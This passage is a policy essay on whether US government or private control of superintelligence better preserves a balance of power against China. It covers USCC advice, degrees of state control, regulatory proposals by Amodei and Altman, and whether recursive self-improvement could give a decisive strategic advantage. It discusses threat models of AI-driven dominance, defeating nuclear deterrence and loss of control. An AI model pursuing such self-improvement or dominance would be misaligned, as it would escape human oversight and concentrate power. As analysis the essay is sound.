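# Government or Private Control of Superintelligence in a US-China Race: Which Better Preserves a Balance of Power

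## The question and its terms

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying, and Americans who expect somebody to succeed disagree about who should control the attempt. Some want the federal government to run a single programme, as it did for the atomic bomb, so that China does not build superintelligence first. Others want competing companies to keep the work, because a government that alone controlled superintelligence could escape its constitutional limits. Both claim to protect a balance of power, but they often mean different balances.

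### The advice to Congress

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) gave Congress an official version of the first proposal on 19 November 2024. Congress created this advisory body in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security. The news site MeriTalk reported that the Commission made 32 recommendations that year. The first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

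The full text, in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), proposes two measures. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would assign AI equipment a "DX rating", the top grade in the system that gives defence orders priority at American suppliers.

The two measures amount to a large procurement budget with priority access to supplies. Neither would put a company under state ownership or close its laboratory, so a member of Congress could vote for both while opposing a state takeover. A government project, in the strict sense, is a single state-directed programme that takes over or replaces the frontier work of private companies. Under private development, several competing companies, regulated or not, build frontier AI and keep control of their models.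 The Commission used the name of a government project but described contracts with private firms, which leaves open who would direct the work and who would hold the result.

The commissioners' findings also do not fit the urgency of their advice very well. They judged the United States and China "neck-and-neck" across emerging technologies as a whole, but in AI they put America ahead in models, advanced chips and total computing power, and credited China with "mixed success". A freelance journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter on the day of publication called the evidence for a race "threadbare". The findings partly support that complaint, although a country can have good reason to protect a lead.

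The fate of the advice is harder to establish. In February 2025 two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still discussing the project with Axios (2025). By November the Commission had other priorities. The ten recommendations in The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* include no public AGI programme. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes a national goal for quantum computing, "Quantum First" by 2030. The commissioners also wanted customers in countries such as China to rent the most powerful permitted AI chips through the cloud instead of buying them. One further recommendation, about advanced technology competition with China, is in a classified annex and may concern AGI.

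The Commission published its next report, USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), on 18 November 2026. One chapter covers China's bid to control the "AI stack", the layers of the industry from chips up to finished models. According to a Chinese-language summary, Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the report makes thirty recommendations. Those on AI would require independent security reviews before Chinese models could be used in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings, and would make chip exporters certify that their sales to China do not take capacity that American firms need. The summary does not mention an AGI programme, but it is a short news item and may omit some of the thirty. Schriver is now the Commission's chair and Kuiken its vice chair. The public record shows at most that the Manhattan Project idea is no longer at the top of the Commission's list, and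 the commissioners may not have changed their minds about it.

### Models, weights and computing power

The Commission's definition of AGI conflates AGI with superintelligence, a flaw that recurs throughout this debate. It covers systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which is AGI, and adds that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is superintelligence. (The online list in USCC's *Recommendations* has "usurp" in place of "surpass".) USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the Commission's researchers on China's open AI strategy, again refers readers to the 2024 definition.

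AGI and superintelligence would affect power differently. A system that equals a competent engineer makes an army or a company more productive, but a rival's system does the same for the rival. A system that outthinks everybody might let its holder dominate all rivals, which is called a decisive strategic advantage. Whether the first superintelligence would confer one is disputed. Anyone who argues for a race to AGI because superintelligence is decisive has left out how AGI would lead to superintelligence.

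A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds the most capable AI models. A model consists largely of numbers called weights. During training, chips run the model on huge amounts of text and other data, adjusting the weights after each batch to bring the model's output a little closer to what the developer wants. Billions of these small corrections produce a model that can write a program or plan a cyberattack. The finished weights are stored as computer files, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. This is why security against theft matters so much in arguments about a race. Some developers, including many Chinese ones, publish their weights for anyone to download.

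Computing power is the amount of arithmetic that a developer's chips can do. Developers need it both to train a model and to run it. A thief with few chips could run only a few copies of a stolen superintelligent model, while the original developer might run millions. A country's lead is the time by which its best AI is ahead of another country's. A state that wants to keep its lead therefore has to guard both its models' weights and its supply of chips.

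The US still has a significant lead over China in available computing power, mainly because of American export limits, according to the Commission's 2026 report, as described in UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC story. Chinese companies had partly got round the limits by using Nvidia chips remotely, through data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. *Two Loops*, by the Commission's researchers, warns that China's factories generate industrial data that can improve its AI without the most advanced hardware, so controls on training chips may not stop it from building an advantage in industrial AI. A country can therefore lead in putting ordinary AI to work while trailing in the race to superintelligence.

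### The wartime project and today's industry

The US government started the original Manhattan Project. Physicists warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and in 1942 the US Army took charge of an effort to build one first. Companies such as DuPont built and ran plants under contract, but the government chose the goal, owned the plants and was the only customer. The project cost about $2 billion, well over $30 billion in today's money, and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. The Washington Times (2024) described it as a secret crash project. Most members of Congress approved the money without knowing its purpose, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. By then, Soviet spies had been passing those details to Moscow for years. The Army tested the first bomb in July 1945.

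By contrast, private companies build frontier AI in late 2026, mostly with private money, and sell it to the public. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; in China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The Commission described some Chinese efforts as "ostensibly private", and a company's legal form is weak evidence of how far the Communist Party can direct it. Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* (2026) summarises a strategy document for the European Commission that attributes 59 notable models in 2025 to American developers, 35 to Chinese developers and two to European ones. Many "notable" models are below the frontier, so the figures measure the breadth of each industry better than they measure the gap between their best models.

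The Army had no existing atomic bomb companies to deal with in 1942, but a government project today would have to buy, direct or absorb firms that already have shareholders and millions of customers. Washington has begun to consider options short of a takeover. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, an August 2026 briefing for lawmakers, discusses one of them, government shareholdings in AI companies. Centralization means merging several frontier AI projects into one, whoever runs the result. It should be treated separately from state control, because companies could merge without government involvement, and a government could direct several companies without merging them.

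### Two balances

A balance between states exists when no country can impose its will on the others. Military force and alliances have usually sustained it, and since 1945 nuclear weapons have too. A balance within a state exists when no person or body can escape the control of the rest. In the United States that depends on courts, elections and Congress's power over the budget. It also depends on an informal check, since a president needs many people to carry out an order and some of them may refuse.

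One arrangement can protect the first balance and damage the second. Suppose China is on course to reach superintelligence a year before anyone else. The US government merges its leading laboratories into one secret programme under the Pentagon, and the programme catches up. Neither country can now dictate to the other, so the balance between states survives. But the president now has systems that can do the work of analysts, investigators, cyber operators and eventually soldiers. Congress knows little about them, and officials can no longer stop the president by refusing to cooperate. Conversely, five competing American companies, each afraid of regulators and of the others, might keep power dispersed at home but lose to a Chinese programme that then coerces all five.

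### Four outcomes

The argument over control is largely an argument about four possible results.

| Who comes out ahead | Balance between states | Balance within the United States |
|---|---|---|
| China's state | Tilts towards Beijing | American institutions survive only as far as Beijing permits |
| An American state project | Tilts towards Washington | The executive may outgrow the courts and Congress |
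| American companies | Tilts towards the United States, less predictably | A company may outgrow the state, or the state may seize the models late |
| Nobody: rough parity | Holds between the two powers; other countries may be exposed to both | Depends on who controls the American systems |

The size of the lead matters in every row but the last. Being three weeks ahead might change very little.

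Opinions about the first row depend partly on what China is trying to do. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to practical use and that AGI is not their goal (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). If he is right, the Chinese government is not racing to build AGI, and an American crash programme might persuade it to start. This weakens the case for haste but does not eliminate it, because Chinese companies may pursue AGI whatever officials intend, and officials can change their minds faster than America could build a programme in response.

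Each arrangement shifts the chance of each outcome, and people also disagree about how bad each outcome would be. The comparison can take the form of a sum:

expected harm of an arrangement = the total, over all four outcomes, of (chance of the outcome under that arrangement × harm of that outcome)

As an invented example, suppose that under private development China's state has a 20% chance of coming out ahead, an American state project has 5% (through a late takeover), American companies have 50%, and the chance of parity is 25%. A government project changes those chances to 10%, 60%, 5% and 25%. If a Chinese lead counts as 100 units of harm and a lead by American companies as 20, the government project removes 10 units of expected harm by making a Chinese lead less likely and 9 by making a corporate lead less likely. But it also raises the American state's chance of coming out ahead by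 55 percentage points, so it reduces expected harm overall only if that outcome counts as less than about 35 units, roughly a third as bad as a Chinese lead. Parity doesn't affect the comparison because its chance stays the same.

Two people can therefore accept every probability in the example and reach opposite conclusions, because one trusts an American government with superintelligence and the other does not. They can also agree about the harms but disagree about whether a government project would halve the chance of a Chinese lead. The harms also depend on oversight, since an American state project overseen by working courts and inspectors would pose different dangers from one that answers only to the president.

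### Balance and victory

Preserving a balance of power and defeating a rival are different goals, but many authors conflate them. For example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 chapter says that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor". It warns that Chinese progress could "tip the global balance of power", yet it sets "U.S. AGI leadership" as the aim of policy, even though by its own account that would also tip the balance.

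That position can be coherent. There are serious reasons to believe that American dominance would be far gentler than Chinese dominance. But that belief is an argument for victory by the better side rather than for a balance of power, and it depends on an assumption about how the winner would behave once nobody could restrain it. A person who cared strictly about balance would also worry about a large American lead, and might prefer parity or a lead too small to exploit. The domestic argument can shift in the same way from favoring balance to favoring one side. Keeping superintelligence out of the government's sole possession does not leave power balanced if a single company ends up with it instead.

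## Forms of government control over AI developers

Government control over an AI developer is a matter of degree. It depends on who decides what the developer trains, who may use the finished model, and who owns the company and its weights. The contracts that the Commission recommended in 2024 would leave every laboratory with its present owners, but the government could still steer a company by being a big enough customer.

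| Step | Who decides what to train | Who may use the model | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | The company | The company's customers | Private shareholders |
| Mandatory testing | The company | The company's customers, after the tests | Private shareholders |
| Power to block | The company, unless an agency refuses | The company's customers, unless an agency refuses | Private shareholders |
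| Defence contract | The company, partly to the military's order | The military on agreed terms, and other customers | Private shareholders |
| Order under the Defense Production Act | The company, with government work first | The government ahead of other customers | Private shareholders |
| Equity stake | The company's directors, with some state influence | The company's customers | Private shareholders and the state |
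| Soft nationalization | Officials, wherever they care about the answer | Whoever officials permit | Private shareholders |
| Single state project | Officials | The state and whoever it admits | The state |

The rows are ordered roughly from weak to strong government control, but a change in one column doesn't always come with changes in the others. A government that buys shares in a company changes the last column and perhaps nothing else. Soft nationalization, meaning state control over a company's key decisions without state ownership, changes the first two columns but not the last.

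On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Official programmes with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their names therefore deal with AI in general, including products already on sale, and their names don't imply that anybody has built superintelligence.

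### Promises, requests and tests

On the same day, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and to make sure the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the faults.

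None of this transfers any decision from a company to the government. Business Standard notes that the Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, so each company presumably picks its own auditor, and its directors are the first to hear of a failed audit. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until Congress does so, a company that breaks its commitments risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

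A government can influence AI developers without using formal powers if they want to avoid its displeasure. OpenAI reportedly delayed its model GPT-5.6 in 2026 at the government's request, without officials using any formal power to block the release. A request has no legal force, but a company that sells to federal agencies and needs export licences has good reasons to grant it. Informal control is also the hardest kind for courts to check, because there may be no written order for a judge to review.

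Mandatory testing replaces the promise with a requirement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came close to this by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists it as defunct. A reporting requirement gives officials information but no power to block a release, so a company could in principle report an alarming result and release the model anyway.

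Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted to close that gap well before the Accord. In June 2026 he called for compulsory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research, and for a government power to block models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In the essay that accompanied the proposal, he also wrote that AI would force people to rethink several areas of policy, including the balance of power between state and society. The two concerns conflict, because any power the government gains to stop dangerous companies also increases its control over companies.

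### The power to say no

On 30 November 2026, Amodei gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed a law requiring frontier developers to undergo risk assessments and independent testing, host outside evaluators and limit the speed of development. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and again before release. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the model, and regulators could block any release, training run or internal use that carried unacceptable risk.

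Regulating a developer's internal use of a model, as well as its sale, matters a great deal for the balance of power. A developer barred only from selling a model could still use millions of copies for its own research, finances or lobbying, and the public might never learn how capable they were. If regulators can act only when a model is sold, the company will already have the power they are supposed to contain.

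Amodei's speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models, though it could use the model for safety work immediately. An agency could extend the wait. It would also set capability thresholds and could stop a company from passing one unless its safety measures had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He gives no values for the thresholds, though most of the law's practical effect would depend on them.

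According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants in law. The difference need not imply bad faith on his part, because a company that waits alone loses ground to rivals that a law would also force to wait. Anthropic has also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls that delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

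Hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would concern how well people can observe what a model is doing (monitorability).

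Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For a passage of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to one in four lowers the perplexity to 4, which is better. An agency could write a perplexity score into a rule, which is an advantage over vague terms like "superhuman."

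A perplexity limit would make a poor rule by itself. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so an agency would need a common test passage and a common unit to compare their models. Developers also improve finished models by rewarding them for solving problems, which can make them much better at mathematics or hacking without improving their prediction of ordinary text. A company could therefore stop just short of the limit and keep adding dangerous skills. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would partly address this problem but would require regulators to use the judgement that a single number would have avoided.

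The bigger gap in OpenAI's text is that it names no enforcer. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and they complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In the post that accompanied the text, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea". Such limits would amount to a stricter Accord if an industry club administered them, and would come close to Amodei's law if a federal agency did.

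A government power to block training would not normally turn private development into a state project. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market, but it does not choose which diseases a drug company studies or take away its patents. Amodei uses the same comparison, with aviation as another example. An agency that can veto a training run cannot order a company to build a military planner, and it does not receive the model's weights.

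When an agency has wide discretion, its power to veto training runs can become a power to direct them. If officials can hold up any run without giving reasons, they could let a company know that approval will come faster if it builds a surveillance tool. The company would still be privately owned, but officials would have started to decide what it trains. They could also approve one company's runs promptly and delay its four competitors by 90 days with each new model. If the companies are only a few months apart, that could be enough to determine which one wins. Published criteria, deadlines and appeals to a court keep officials from using a veto this way, but Amodei's outline has little detail on these safeguards.

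Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. This is a safeguard because, if California keeps its own rules, a president cannot waive them as a favour to an obedient company. However, developers would face more regulators, some of whom might use their powers badly.

Other critics think the whole package is too weak. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's standard of responsible practice "woefully inadequate". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban that applied to everybody would fall outside the scale of government control, since there would be no developers left to control. But a ban that applied to companies and exempted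 the armed forces would give the government a monopoly on the right to build superintelligence without nationalizing anything, so people who support a ban to prevent concentrated power have reason to check its exemptions.

All of these proposals require Congress to act. The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely.

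### Contracts, favours and orders

Government can also get what it wants from developers by paying them. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Such a contract buys the use of a model on terms both sides have accepted, and either side can withdraw. The company still chooses what to train, though a large customer's wishes have some influence. Disputes over the terms can become serious, as the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic did in early 2026.

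Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared it with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He directed the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers to the government's scientific data, and to use this platform to train AI models and agents for fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. In December 2025 it signed cooperation agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

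The Genesis Mission is labeled a new Manhattan Project, and several of its laboratories began as wartime bomb sites, but it is a research partnership that gives the government less control. The government directed the whole wartime effort. Under the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy does not decide what OpenAI trains next, and the company still owns its models' weights and sells its models to other customers. The mission's stated aim is to speed up science, with no mention of reaching superintelligence before China.

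The Genesis platform could still become the foundation for a government frontier AI programme. It brings together computers, secure buildings, scientists with clearances and data that companies lack, all of which such a programme would need. The programme would also need far more chips and the best engineers from private laboratories, but the order does not requisition either.

The Trump administration's list of "national champions" is mostly export promotion, although the name suggests state capitalism. On 15 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would give the title to more than two dozen companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to its story in CNA, *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration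 to name Nvidia, Microsoft* reports that the chosen firms could receive faster export licences, help with foreign operations and federal financing.

On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced 33 industry consortia that will sell packages of American chips, models and applications abroad. According to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, 19 companies lead them, and selection brings government support but no export contract. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese news report, treats the champions list as a separate plan. The newspaper's sources may have been describing the consortia, or a further list may follow. Neither programme, as described, gives officials a say in what a company trains.

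Favours do create dependence, however. IT之家 also reports that the department tightened its rules on advanced chips the same day. An exporter now needs a licence to ship them to a foreign data centre that might supply large amounts of computing power to companies in restricted countries. The department can thus slow a company's foreign sales or speed them up. A company that has built its business around fast licences will hesitate to refuse the officials who grant them.

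The first means of compulsion is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War and has to renew periodically. The Act lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other work. The "DX rating" in the Commission's advice is part of this priority system. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, and the Act protects a company that obeys from claims by customers whose orders it delays. Trump used the Act in March 2020 to make General Motors give priority to ventilators for Covid patients. Biden's reporting rule for AI developers relied on another part of the Act, which lets the government collect information from industry.

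The government could plausibly use the Act to put its own work first in a company's data centres, but it is much less clear that it could use the Act to dictate a model's behaviour. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject a rated order for a product or service that it does not provide, and a developer could argue that it has never sold a version of its model without safeguards. Officials could answer that removing the safeguards is a minor adjustment to an existing product. No court has settled the question. A president who won on this point could use the Act to control what AI systems will and will not do, as well as whose orders come first.

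### Shares, vetoes and bankruptcies

Altman has reportedly suggested that the public should own 5% of each leading developer, while Senator Sanders wants 50%. A stake of either size would give control only through the rights attached to the shares.

If each share carries one vote, a government with a 5% stake needs allies holding about another 45% to win a contested vote. Some technology founders hold special shares with extra votes, which would weaken the government's 5% further. With exactly 50%, the government could block any ordinary resolution but could not pass one alone, since that takes a majority. In practice, a shareholder that large would probably get most of what it wanted through private discussions.

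Two deals from 2025 show that a government's control over a company can differ greatly from its ownership stake. In June, the US government approved the sale of U.S. Steel to a Japanese company in return for a single "golden share", which carries no claim on profits but lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants or moving the headquarters abroad. In August, it took nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel but accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. A golden share in an AI developer, with a veto over training runs or the sale of model weights, would give the state far more control than 5% of the ordinary shares.

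A 5% stake gives the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates, but not control. Officials might hesitate to block a profitable model because doing so would reduce the value of the public's shares. Holding the same stake in every leading developer would at least give the government no reason to favour one of them. Much also depends on who votes the shares. Independent trustees who hold them for the public would add another centre of power, but if the president could instruct the trustees, the stake would strengthen an office that already commands the army.

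The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have proposed that the government take AI companies into public ownership when they fail. This would cost less than buying a healthy company and would force nobody to sell. State ownership would not have to mean a state monopoly, because a public laboratory could operate alongside private competitors and give citizens an alternative to them.

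A government might gain little by taking over a bankrupt developer. The company's best people would probably leave before the bankruptcy proceedings ended, its chips would be ageing, and it may not have had a frontier model to begin with if it had failed commercially. A government can also rescue a company without directing it. The US government took about 61% of General Motors in 2009, left its managers to run the business and sold its last shares in 2013. But if most frontier developers failed together, taking them over would create something close to a single state project.

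### Control without ownership, and then with it

Soft nationalization can happen through separate acts of pressure rather than a single law or purchase, while the company still looks private to the public. An official can hold up a licence, move a contract to a competitor, extend a waiting period or mention the Defense Production Act in a meeting. A court can review each act but will struggle to recognize the pattern they form, especially if the company prefers not to complain.

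The label "nationalized" is easy to overuse. Inspectors can limit a bank's business, and arms makers depend on one customer, but few people would call either industry nationalized. A better test is whether a company can refuse officials on an important decision, such as what to train or whom to serve, and survive. By that standard, the United States had not nationalized its frontier developers, softly or otherwise, by the end of November 2026. OpenAI paused training in September and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, and neither company cited a government order. Amodei's request for an agency with the power to stop developers would make little sense if officials already ran them.

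Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, with a report due within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if the period began that day. The report itself would give the government no control over developers, but if the Force grew into an office that coordinated testing, export licences and defence contracts, officials could combine powers that are now separate and bargain with a company over all of them at once.

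A president who wanted to go further and take over the laboratories would face a legal barrier. President Truman tried to seize the country's steel mills in April 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, six to three, because Congress had not given him that power. A state takeover of AI companies would likewise need a law, and the Constitution requires compensation for property the government takes. Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026 was the largest in history, according to The Business Times, which gives some idea of how much the government might owe. The cost and publicity make open nationalization harder than the quiet kind, so a government in a hurry has good reason to prefer the latter.

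Centralization faces a lower barrier than government ownership. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for defence purposes, and companies that act within them gain a defence against antitrust suits. If a court accepted so broad a use of the Act, the leading developers could pool their chips and researchers under federal supervision. The country would then have only one frontier effort, but private investors would still own the companies in it.

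## Whether the first superintelligence would be decisive

People who want a crash programme and people who fear a government monopoly both tend to assume that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, it would be dangerous for the United States to come second to China or to let a single domestic institution control superintelligence.

The first superintelligence would be decisive if its holder could impose its will on any other state, or any plausible coalition of states, before one of them built its own superintelligence or found another way to resist. Being first does not guarantee this, because a country that builds superintelligence four months before its rival but needs a year to turn it into weapons will lose its lead before the weapons are ready.

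### A sudden jump and a broken deterrent

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this premise for the sake of argument and identify two conditions that would have to hold for it to be true.

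The first condition is that military capability rises suddenly rather than gradually. If each new model is only a little better than the last, other states can build their own and stay roughly level. Gradual progress also gives them time to interfere. Katzke and Futerman think a leader is unlikely to pull away through small gains that add up, because the states falling behind would see it coming and the gains would spread across borders.

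A gradual lead can be decisive against a rival that fails to respond. Britain built its lead in steam power and iron over decades, in plain view, and a fairly small British force still defeated Qing China in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842. Today's China has its own frontier AI developers, so it is much less likely to fail to respond.

The second condition is that superintelligence defeats nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power deters attack because enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker's cities. To escape that threat, an attacker has to destroy nearly all the weapons first, shoot down the rest, or block the launch order. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the usual fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that stops every missile.

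Disarming a nuclear rival would be very hard because a single surviving missile submarine could destroy several cities. Suppose a country keeps five such submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 99% each, the chance rises to about 95%, which still leaves a one-in-twenty risk of catastrophe. The searches might not be independent, though, because one discovery, such as a reliable way to detect a submarine's wake, could expose the whole fleet at once.

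The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. He also asks how we can usefully define something we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their reply is a reason not to dismiss the danger outright, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely. Fearon's case looks stronger for physical weapons, because the defender needs only a few of them to survive and can use its own slightly older AI to hide them.

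But Katzke and Futerman's second condition may be too strict. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, but they did not protect it from economic failure and political revolt. Amodei was referring to that year when he wrote in 2024 that democracies could use AI to achieve an "eternal 1991". A state can credibly threaten to launch missiles if it is invaded, but much less credibly if its export industry is ruined or its banking system is hacked. It could therefore lose most of its freedom of action without ever reaching a point where using its weapons made sense. But such economic pressure usually takes years, and in that time the weaker state could build its own superintelligence.

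### How a short lead could grow

The most likely source of a sudden jump is AI that does AI research. A company could train a model that writes code, runs experiments and finds cheaper ways to train models, then run thousands of copies around the clock. Their discoveries would go into the next model, which would be a better researcher and make discoveries faster. A company that started this cycle a few months before its rivals could be far ahead by the time they started.

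The effect depends on how fast capability doubles:

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

Suppose capability doubles every four months. A four-month lead then makes the leader's AI twice as capable as the follower's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lead is four doublings, which makes the leader's AI 16 times as capable.

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
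|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

An AI that scores 16 times higher on some scale does not give its owner 16 times the military power, and nobody knows how these multiples translate into military power. The table also keeps the lead fixed in months, so the follower reaches each milestone four months after the leader and then speeds up as well. If progress stalls because chips run short, the follower catches up four months after the leader stalls. The leader therefore has a brief period of great superiority, which it will lose unless it acts during that time.

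AI progress can also accelerate without making anyone dominant. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which improvements shared between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. Discoveries spread when researchers change jobs, companies publish weights, and spies steal secrets. If most discoveries spread in these ways, everyone speeds up together and the leader stays only slightly ahead.

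### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate how strong the cycle is now. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up by itself, with no growth in human staff or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires:

return to research × research effort gained per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1

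The first term compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Efficiency is higher when training a model to a given level takes less computing power. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the term is about 1. Capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Based on the data, the third term appears to be about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. To keep the cycle going, those 7 points would have to triple research effort in turn, or raise it by about 15% per point.

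The best available evidence suggests the actual figure is lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

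On those figures, the cycle amplifies progress and then fades. Each improvement leads to another about 60% as large (9 ÷ 15), so a first gain of 10% is followed by gains of 6%, 3.6% and so on, for a total of about 25%. That would be useful to whoever is ahead, but it is far short of an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and say the engineers probably overstated their gains, which would make the true figure even lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the recent figure is probably higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that a system can become self-amplifying before its progress visibly speeds up, so the cycle could pass the threshold without anyone noticing.

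Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index, finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Forecasters disagree about how long that will last. In a 2025 study, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power (chips multiplied by efficiency) would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Even such an AI would not guarantee faster progress, because new ideas may get harder to find with each generation of researchers, human or artificial.

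Computing power could be a tighter limit than ideas. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a developer has enough chips to exploit them:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

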